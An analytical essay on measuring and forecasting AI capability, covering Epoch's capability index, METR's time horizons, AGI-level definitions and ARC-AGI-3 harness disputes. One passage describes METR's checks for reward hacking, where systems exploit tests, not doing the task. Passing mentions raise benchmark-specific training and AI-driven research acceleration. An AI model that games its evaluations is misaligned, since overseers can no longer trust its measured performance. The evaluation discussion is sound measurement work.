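Each model is 20 points more capable than the one above it. On the easier benchmark, the first step adds 22 percentage points and the second adds only 4, so progress seems to have almost stopped. On the harder benchmark, the two steps are equal. Because the models have scores on both benchmarks, a statistician can tell that the flattening comes from the easier one.

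Epoch starts with only the scores and uses item response theory to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce them. If one model scores 88% on the harder benchmark and another scores 27%, the curve places the first model 20 points above the benchmark's difficulty and the second 10 points below it, so the models are 30 points apart. The index includes about 200 models and 50 benchmarks, according to Gregory Lewis's *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026). The typical model has scores on fewer than half of the benchmarks, so many comparisons depend on chains of other models.

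The scale's zero and the size of a point are both arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius. Epoch first gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7, then 150 after changing the scale.

Epoch estimates that the best ECI score has risen by about 14–15 points a year since progress sped up in spring 2024. At that rate, if the best model scored 50% on the harder benchmark, its successor a year later would score about 81%. A linear trend on the ECI can continue after both benchmarks have saturated, as long as someone keeps adding harder ones.

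The forecast also requires the slope of that line to stay the same, and evidence from Anthropic suggests that it may not. METR examined the company's internal data from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it considered this figure very uncertain.

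Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes much of the acceleration in public models to Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in computing power does not. Outsiders can't settle the dispute, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

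### How METR measures a time horizon

The time horizon has a more intuitive unit. METR notes its resemblance to Richard Ngo's "t-AGI", a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts are given time t. It also resembles Karnofsky's progression from one-second tasks to longer ones. METR's measure covers a narrower range of work, mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

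METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR first pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as possible. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if three people finish in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. METR estimates the length of tasks for which it has no reliable measurements.

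METR then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

Probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b(log₂h − log₂t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, b is the steepness of the curve, and h is the 50% time horizon. Suppose a system has a horizon of two hours and a steepness of 0.6:

| Human time for the task | Chance that the system succeeds |
|---|---|
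| 30 minutes | 77% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

The horizon depends heavily on the success rate that the forecaster requires. This system's horizon is 24 minutes at 80% and about 36 seconds at 99%. METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% horizon, which would take many more tasks to measure, most of them very short.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time people take to do the task, though they are often misread as the time the AI works. AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length. METR found that on tasks taking people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% success rate that defines the horizon is therefore partly the share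 of tasks of that length that the AI has matched.

Several short tasks do not add up to a long one. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each do one. A long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

METR also checks for "reward hacking", in which a system gets a high score by exploiting the test instead of doing the task. Software and human reviewers flag suspicious runs, which METR may then rescore. Suppose that, instead of the results in the table, a system has 40 honest successes, 20 cheats and 40 failures in 100 attempts at four-hour tasks. Its success rate is 40% if cheats count as failures, 50% if they are discarded, and 60% if they count as successes. If the success curve keeps the same steepness,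 the horizon would be 2.5, 4 or 6.4 hours, respectively. A change in how often models cheat, or in how testers score cheating, can therefore look like more than a doubling in capability.

### Three doubling times

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and finds that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It adds that growth may have accelerated in 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) published a revised set of tasks, on which the horizon has grown faster in recent years. The last column of the next table extends each trend to a horizon of 160 hours, or four working weeks, starting from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 320 minutes when it came out in November 2025.

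| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon reaches 160 hours in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times | August 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | February 2027 |

The choice of period moves the extrapolated date by almost a year and a half, and the choice of tasks also affects it. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. On the new set, two versions of GPT-4 had time horizons 35% and 57% shorter than before, while GPT-5's was 55% longer. This made the trend line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 even though the models hadn't changed.

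*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a response to the revision, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 110 days. It predicts that growth will return to a slower rate in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computation. Developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total budget only while it is a small share of that budget.

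METR originally defended its forecasts by arguing that rapid growth makes measurement errors less important. If every horizon is ten times too long, correcting them delays the forecast by 3.3 doublings, or about two years at the seven-month pace. At the fastest pace in the table, the delay is less than ten months. This argument holds only if the horizons of all models are wrong by the same factor, because an error that grows as tasks get longer also changes the slope of the trend.

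Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always add the same difficulty for AI. Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

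This could explain part of the fast growth since 2024, because the best models crossed much of that easy stretch during that year. It cannot explain all of it, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past the easy stretch in February 2025, with a horizon of about an hour, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. That is a doubling every 3.7 months, still much faster than the long-run trend, though this rate is based on just two models.

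### The top of the test suite

A time horizon has no maximum in principle, but a tester can measure it only with tasks long enough for the AI to fail. METR's revised suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five and relied on estimates for the other 26.

The uncertainty grows quickly as a model approaches this limit. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) reported in March that leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the suite, reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%. Errors in the human times may also inflate the best models' horizons. One correction would lower these horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

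In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A forecaster could still draw a line through the earlier points, but new measurements could no longer show clearly whether progress still followed it.

METR published a new evaluation in November, described in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the evaluation adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and finds that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, and they were worse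 than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Adding such tasks makes the suite more like real research, but it also changes what the horizon measures. If a 2025 model completed ten-hour programming tasks and a 2026 model is tested on ten-hour tasks that require judgment, the later model may have a shorter horizon despite being better at both kinds of task. Testing the older models on the new tasks would solve this, but METR could re-estimate the horizons of only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others.

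### Lewis's argument about the vertical axis

Lewis argues that the ECI's nearly straight line and the time horizon's upward curve show essentially the same trend on different vertical axes.

He begins with the formula that converts scores into capability. Suppose three successive models score 50%, 73% and 88% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The ECI's logistic curve puts them 0, 1 and 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty, so progress is steady. If scores instead rose linearly with capability, the second step would be about two thirds as large as the first, and progress would seem to be slowing. The data do not clearly favour either shape. In the paper behind the ECI, a logistic curve and a straight line cut off at both ends explained almost the same fraction of the variation in scores, 0.864 and 0.868.

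Lewis considers this a minor problem for the overall shape of the chart. Ranking the models from worst to best gives numbers that correlate at about 0.97 with their ECI scores, so the scatter of points looks much the same. He is more concerned that the method assumes the curves for all benchmarks have the same shape and differ only in position and slope. Without that assumption, the data give only the order of the models. Even if every benchmark fitted the curve perfectly, the ECI would measure the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, which need not rise at the same rate as the capability the questions are meant to test.

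Benchmarks also change with the models, because developers design them to tell current systems apart. From 2024, many new benchmarks tested mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, just as companies began to release models trained to reason. Lewis finds that the slopes of these newer benchmarks are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of older ones. If testers measure more of what new models are especially good at, progress can appear to accelerate even if the models' other abilities improve at the old rate.

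Epoch checked the acceleration against other evidence and found a similar change in 2024 in a group of mathematics benchmarks and in time horizons, but not in a programming benchmark called WeirdML. Lewis replies that most of the mathematics benchmarks are also new and steep, while WeirdML has a gentler slope. He admits that the evidence is far from conclusive. The method would also find steeper slopes if capability really accelerated and the newer benchmarks happened to be better at separating models. He did not recalculate the index using only earlier or only later benchmarks, and he doubts that this would be a fair test with such sparse data.

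METR's success curve for time horizons is the same as Epoch's if C stands for log₂h and D for log₂t. METR bases a task's difficulty on human working time, while Epoch estimates it from the models' scores. On METR's tasks, each additional 6 percentage points in the total score corresponds to about one doubling of the horizon, so a model whose score rises steadily has an exponentially growing time horizon.

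The ECI's linear trend and the time horizon's exponential trend also describe about the same rate of progress. Naam reports that about five ECI points have corresponded to one doubling of the 80% horizon. At 14–15 points a year, the ECI implies nearly three doublings a year, or one about every four months, which is close to METR's doubling time since 2023.

Lewis suspects that they share the same distortion in 2024. METR's suite combines very short tasks, which take people seconds, with much longer ones. Progress speeds up when models have solved about a quarter of the tasks, which is roughly where the short ones run out. Long tasks should also separate models more sharply, since errors build up over many steps. He also notes that a model's horizon can fall when it does better on easy tasks, though it should not. Changing the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeds at every short task it failed lowers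 its horizon by about 25%, because the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

The exponential might also come from people, since Lewis proposes that the time a person needs grows exponentially as a task becomes harder for that person. An adult recalls an answer from the times tables almost instantly, but might need weeks with textbooks to solve a question from a doctoral exam. Few people would conclude that a mathematics student is many thousands of times as capable as that adult. Task lengths also depend on who does the work. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as outside contractors on tasks from METR's code.

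If hours are treated as equal units of capability, a single model update would count as a greater advance than all the AI progress before it. Lewis gives time horizons of 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, after METR corrected an error in its calculations. The increase of 426 minutes is larger than the entire horizon of Opus 4.5. On a logarithmic scale, the same increase is 1.3 doublings, which is large but plausible.

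METR fitted an exponential because it matched the horizons of models from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did, and because METR found similar trends in other kinds of work. Neither reason depends on hours being units of capability. Epoch, according to Lewis, maintains that the ECI is linear in capability, or at least in how impressive a model is. His argument is a stronger objection to that more ambitious claim than to METR's.

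Forecasters can predict when the horizon will next double even if a doubling is not a fixed amount of capability, so that objection is also weaker against forecasting than it first appears. If the logarithm of the horizon follows a straight line, the horizon reaches 160 hours on the same date whether a chart shows hours, logarithms or ECI points. Changing the scale only makes the curve look steeper or flatter.

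The 2024 acceleration matters much more, because it determines which trend to extend. If the faster growth comes partly from how METR and Epoch put their tests together, the growth rate may change again when they add new tests. A forecaster would then have little reason to prefer February 2027 over July 2028 as the forecast date for 160-hour tasks.

Forecasting a date also requires a threshold with a known meaning. Lewis argues that forecasters often postpone this problem by choosing a horizon, such as one month, and assuming that reaching it will transform the economy. He prefers measures that are clearly important in themselves. A doubling of unemployment would matter to almost everyone, whereas it is unclear why anyone should care about an ECI of 300. But unemployment would show AI's effects only after they had happened, so it is a poor early warning.

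### How the forecasts have turned out

Several forecasts on these scales are now old enough to check, at least roughly.

| Forecast | Prediction | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-month doubling, extended from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 | About 3.4 hours in February 2026 | About 12 hours for Opus 4.6 |
| Ajeya Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February, above the reliable limit of 16 hours by May |
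| *Think Fast*, 2026, for answers without written reasoning | Over 7 minutes by 2028 | Probably 15–40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra in 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a fast scenario from 2025 | Tasks that take people months by late 2026 | 30–40 hours |

The seven-month trend was too slow. Its prediction of 3.4 hours is below the confidence interval for Opus 4.6. METR had warned in 2025 that the recent, faster trend might predict better, and that using it would make the forecast date for month-long tasks about two and a half years earlier. So far, the faster trend has been more accurate.

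The long-run trend implied a time horizon of slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised her median forecast to 24 hours to allow for some acceleration, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Within weeks, Opus 4.6 had reached half her median, and she wrote that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative". But METR's suite could not reliably distinguish a 24-hour horizon from a 60-hour one, so its measurements can't show how far off she was.

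*Think Fast* tested models that had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. It used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict a time horizon of 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* then ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on the same tasks and roughly estimated its horizon at between 8 minutes and an hour. The UK's AI Security Institute separately got 30 minutes on mathematics alone. This is a good out-of-sample test because Astra came out after the forecast. Even 8 minutes exceeds the prediction for 2028, but the exact size of the miss is unclear because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks.

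The *AI 2027* scenario assumed a rapid takeoff and overestimated progress on these tests, whereas extending the measured trend underestimated it. The estimate of 30–40 hours comes from Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, who based it on the relation between capability indexes and time horizons. This estimate is indirect, but it would have to be several times too low for the scenario to be right.

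Naam finds much shorter time horizons on real work. AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks that take employees about nine minutes at Google and, after he adjusts for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons he derives from the ECI are 41 and 33 times as long. Employees' familiarity with the work probably explains much of the gap. If they do their own company's tasks ten times as fast as METR's contractors would, the remaining gap is a factor of three or four, which would come from everything else, including vague instructions and results that are hard to check.

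Naam's more important claim is that horizons on real tasks are growing much more slowly than forecasters expected. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to these four figures, with each group of tasks placed at its geometric midpoint, gives rough horizons:

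| Success rate required | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | About 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | About 19 months |

The two success rates lead to opposite conclusions. At a 50% success rate, the horizon on real tasks is short but growing at a pace between METR's long-run and recent trends. At 80%, the horizon has hardly moved, as Naam argues. The agents became much better at long tasks but improved much less on short ones, so their success rate now falls more slowly as tasks get longer. The 80% figures are less certain because they require extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours.

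METR assumes that time horizons at higher success rates follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon. On METR's tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at nearly the same rate, so a forecaster can treat the stricter standard as a fixed delay. If OpenAI's figures are typical of real work, that delay is getting longer, and the 50% trend would give much too early a date for when AI will do a job without supervision.

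### Which abilities are still missing

A time horizon or an ECI score doesn't show which human abilities AI has yet to match, whereas the share measure at least starts with a list of them. A model with an ECI of 160 may be unable to learn from last week's work or to judge distances in a photograph, and a model with a higher score may be no better at either.

A single horizon leaves out large differences between kinds of task. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics are similar to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. If the horizons for computer use and software both doubled every 131 days, computer use would stay about two years behind. METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes, when its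 horizon for software was about two hours, a gap of similar size.

Success rates also vary widely within one occupation. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but only 35% of those that involved starting a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. A forecaster who knew only the average horizon would not know which of these tasks still needed a person.

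The ECI can even hide the complete absence of an ability. As Lewis understands it, Epoch ignores vision benchmarks when it scores a model that cannot process images. GPT-4, by contrast, received none of the 20 points for sight and hearing in the AGI Score. Adding weak vision to a model could therefore lower its ECI score, because its poor results on those benchmarks would start to count, whereas a new ability can never lower the total on a share measure with a fixed list.

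## Levels that would signal general AI

Forecasters can use a trend to predict when general AI will arrive only if they first name the level at which it arrives. People make three claims about such levels. A level is necessary if every general AI would reach it, and sufficient if every system that reaches it is general. It is an indicator if large effects on society tend to follow soon after a system reaches it, whether or not the system is general.

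Learning English illustrates the difference. Knowing the word "yesterday" is necessary for fluency but not sufficient, because many beginners know it too. Writing a well-reviewed English novel is sufficient but not necessary, because most fluent speakers never do it. Moving to Ireland is neither, but it is a good sign that someone will soon speak English well.

If a trend reaches a necessary level in 2029 and a sufficient one in 2036, general AI should arrive between those years. A forecaster who mistakes the necessary level for a sufficient one may predict it up to seven years too early. A level that is only an indicator doesn't set an earliest or latest date, but it may be enough for a government preparing for the effects.

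### Full marks on a list of abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AGI Score of 100%, which makes that score both necessary and sufficient by definition. But a full score is not necessary for what most people mean by general intelligence. A deaf adult would lose most of the ten points for auditory processing, and nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Khoja's threshold of 95% would exclude the same person. Whether a full score is sufficient depends on the list of abilities, since a system could earn full marks and still fail at something the list omits.

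Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a significant weakness in any of their ten faculties to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. That makes a score above the human median on all ten sound like a necessary level, but few people would reach it. If the faculties were independent, the proportion of people above the median on all ten would be 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. Human abilities are correlated, which raises the figure. If scores follow bell curves and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, the proportion is

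1 / (10 + 1) ≈ 9%

Since 91% of people are below the median in at least one faculty, a machine could also be below the median in at least one and still be as general as most people.

On the same assumptions, only about one person in 100,000 reaches the 99th percentile on all ten, which makes that level a better candidate for a sufficient threshold. Burnell and colleagues would still want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions from it, because no practical sample captures the full range of human ability. The level is also an incomplete indicator, since two systems with the same profile could have very different effects. They want separate tests of a system's propensities, such as how readily it takes risks, and of how it performs in the setting where people will use it.

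### The Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), an earlier proposal from Google DeepMind, replaces the single threshold with a grid. It rates systems by performance (how they compare with people at a task) and generality (the range of tasks on which they reach that standard).

| Performance | Standard | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
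|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammar checkers | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

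Above the lowest level, the percentiles refer only to people who have the relevant skill. For writing in English, that means literate adults who are fluent in the language. A general system's overall rating is the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks. The chatbots of 2023 were "competent" at short essays but only "emerging" at mathematics and most other tasks, so their overall rating was "emerging".

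Familiar definitions of AGI correspond to different levels of this grid, so two people can agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that existing chatbots were AGIs, which corresponds to Emerging. Shane Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do, corresponds to Competent. OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Morris and colleagues match it with Exceptional.

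Morris and colleagues write that a tester can show that a system has not reached a level just by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Showing that it has reached the level is harder, because nobody can list every task. They propose a benchmark to which testers keep adding new tasks. Once a system passes a very high share of the tasks, including the new ones, its remaining failures should be too unusual to matter in practice. They don't specify the required share, such as 90%, but they doubt that it should be 100%, since individual people also fail at some tasks.

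These rules can conflict. Suppose a system passes 99 tasks out of 100 but fails one that any adult can do. It would be disqualified under the search for counterexamples but would probably qualify on its pass rate. The pass rate also depends on which tasks testers choose. If a system passes 95 of 100 tasks, then only five of 20 new ones designed to expose its weaknesses, its pass rate falls to 83% even though the system hasn't changed.

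A short list of decisive tasks isn't a much better test for general AI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five, including cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen and writing a bug-free program of 10,000 lines. Cooking needs a body, and most people can't write the program, so neither is necessary for general intelligence. Morris and colleagues doubt that passing all five would be enough.

"Levels of AGI" suggests that a Competent AGI may bring rapid social change, so reaching that level could be a sign that such change is coming. This is plausible, but no system had reached that level in 2023, so there were no cases to check it against.

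### Jobs and time horizons

Few people would deny the importance of machines being able to do nearly all paid work, but a large collection of specialised machines could do it, so near-total automation is not strictly sufficient for general AI. It is also not necessary, if automation means that machines actually do the work, because laws or customers' preferences could keep a general AI out of many jobs. This is one reason Morris and colleagues judge systems by what they could do rather than by how they are used. Mass automation also comes too late to be a useful indicator, because it is one of the effects that forecasters want to predict.

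A time horizon measured mainly on software tasks can't be sufficient, since a system could write programs for weeks and still be poor at using a computer by sight. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses it for a narrower purpose. It forecasts when an "automated coder" could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company, and takes a long enough horizon as the sign that one has arrived. How long is long enough is a matter of judgment. If h₁ and h₂ are two candidate lengths, choosing the longer one delays the forecast by

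Delay = doubling time × log₂(h₂ / h₁)

Going from a working month of 160 hours to a working year of about 2,000 takes 3.6 doublings. These would take 11 months at METR's fastest doubling time of 89 days, and almost two years at its long-run doubling time of 196 days.

### ARC-AGI-3 as a test of sufficiency

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, is a recent case of machines mastering a test that had looked like a good sign of general intelligence. Its 135 small games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal, then use that knowledge on harder levels. People with no training solved all of the games.

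The score measures efficiency as well as success. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the rule for each level at launch:

Level score = (human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1

An AI that takes 100 actions where the human baseline is 10 scores 1%. Under this rule, a total score of 63% could come from a system that solved every level with 26% more actions than the baseline, or from one that solved about 63% of the levels efficiently and failed the rest.

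The best model at launch scored 0.37%, or 0.5% after ARC Prize revised its paper in April. Later scores depended heavily on the harness:

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider's own context management |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
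| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The December figures come from Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), a short news report on the foundation's results. OpenAI measured the 38.3% itself, and that figure probably isn't fully comparable with the 7.8% beside it. It is nearly five times as high, but OpenAI claims only a tripling in the title of *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

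ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how the two harnesses differ. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. The other harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations. Astra scored 96.7% on this second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7% on the standard harness at maximum effort.

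Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the second harness as inaccessible to rival developers, while The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that it uses documented features that any developer can call. Both can be true, since the features are open to OpenAI's customers but don't run on its competitors' models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet objects to software built for the benchmark but accepts general settings available to every user, provided that testers report them and the cost.

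OpenAI announced that Astra had saturated the test. Its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might later date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI because the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world. It does believe that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 on the standard harness.

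There is a strong case that a high score on one benchmark isn't enough to signal general AI. The Next Web reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis ran Astra on other benchmarks, the model did worse than its predecessor on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games called Witness, on which Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. In one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way, it did worse than the older model. Witness's creator, Guanghan Ning, thinks these results are consistent with training on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, though his test can't show what Anthropic used.

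A system can also pass a test for the wrong reason. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a game in which Opus 4.7 solved the first level in 37 actions based on a mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. That level could be solved despite the mistake, but the next one required the real rule, which involved matching shapes and pushing, and the model never recovered.

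ARC Prize's claim of necessity is easier to dispute. People playing these games remember their reasoning between moves. The Decoder reports that the standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move and had only written notes might also do badly. Astra's score of 62.7% is therefore only weak evidence against its being general, and its score of 99.9% is also weak evidence in favor.

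OpenAI defines AGI in terms of work, which the games don't measure. In a report on Astra's two scores, EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI published no GDPval result for the model. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, an internal successor, but this gain doesn't show how either model would score on the original GDPval.

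### The AI effect

ARC Prize's refusal may look like the AI effect, the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The historian Pamela McCorduck described this as a recurring pattern in AI research. A saying known as Tesler's theorem defines AI as whatever hasn't been done yet.

The charge is mostly unfair here, because ARC Prize warned when it launched the test that saturating it would not prove AGI. But it wrongly expected machines to keep needing more actions than people. With OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of levels. Faisal reports that the foundation now plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test the ability to invent new ideas. As long as testers choose new tasks because machines fail at them, each new test will start with low scores. Those scores show that a gap exists, but not how large it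 is compared with everything machines can already do.

Changing one's mind about a test can be reasonable. Many people once took world-class chess as a sign of general intelligence. Deep Blue then reached that level by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing else. That was good evidence that playing chess well had never been sufficient for general intelligence. The AI effect is a problem when people drop a standard only because a machine has met it.

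Dismissing abilities once machines have matched them can distort the share measure. In the toy case of ten abilities, AI had matched six by 2026. If forecasters strike out two of the six as mere computation and replace them with two that machines lack, the share falls from 60% to 40%, its 2023 level. Freezing the list before the results come in prevents this, but it also locks in any mistakes.

### The height of the line

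Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that any such line can predict when smarter-than-human AI will arrive. *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, on the book's companion site, accepts that a line that has been straight for years often continues for another year or two, but argues that nobody knows which outcome each height of the line corresponds to.

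The site's example is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8. Forecasters can extend a trend in perplexity, but they can't use that trend to work out how well a future model will play chess. They have to run the model to find out. They also can't use it to work out the point at which an AI could kill everyone, where the stakes are higher.

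In July 2026, for example, Alberto remarked in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that extending the trend line would have ARC-AGI-3 saturated by the end of the year. With providers' own context management, the test was saturated by September. The extrapolation was about right, but people still disagreed about what the result meant.

One reply is that each level of the share measure already has a meaning because it refers to specific human abilities. If machines have matched eight of ten listed abilities, we can name those eight, whereas a perplexity of 8 doesn't describe any human ability. This answers the objection if we want to know which listed abilities machines have, but not if we want to know how reaching 80% would affect the world.

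Forecasters can also use earlier systems to learn how a measure such as perplexity corresponds to an outcome. Given the perplexity and chess rating of ten models, a statistician could roughly predict an eleventh model's rating from its perplexity. This only works for outcomes that existing systems already produce to some degree. Yudkowsky and Soares worry about outcomes that no system has come close to producing, so there is no data to fit.

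A third reply accepts the uncertainty and works out what it costs:

Uncertainty in the date = uncertainty in the level / yearly rise

If the critical level on Epoch's index lay somewhere within a 30-point range, and the index rose 14–15 points a year, the date of reaching that level would be uncertain by about two years. That would be acceptable for a forecast, but the 30-point range would need to be justified, and ranges that reflect the real uncertainty can be much wider. Davidson's plausible range for effective compute spans seven orders of magnitude. At half an order of magnitude a year, his figure for human investment alone, the dates would span 14 years.

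Perplexity is again being seriously proposed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to track progress and pace development. It could help show whether progress is speeding up, even if nobody can say what a given value means. But using it to decide when to stop would require choosing a particular level, and the objection that nobody knows what a given level means applies fully to that use.

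### Large effects below a full score

AI may have large effects before it becomes general. Suppose that AI research requires six of the ten abilities on a list. A system with exactly those six could automate the research at a share of 60%, while a system missing one of them might be unable to even at 90%. Between 60% and 90%, the share is therefore a poor indicator of whether a system can automate AI research, and a forecaster would do better to track the six abilities.

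GPT-5.6 Sol is an uneven system with useful research skills. It scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, and OpenAI wrote that it was puzzled by the low scores of a model that had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. Alberto adds that, according to OpenAI, Sol had autonomously carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model. These are OpenAI's own claims. More independent evidence comes from METR, which attributed most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark index to the use of AI in research, though with great uncertainty.

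The order in which machines gain abilities matters. Morris and colleagues suggest that the ability to learn new skills may speed up progress towards the next level. They also warn that a system that is strong at chemical engineering but weak at ethical reasoning could be dangerous. The share of abilities matched doesn't capture this risk, because it would be the same at every step whichever of the two abilities came first.

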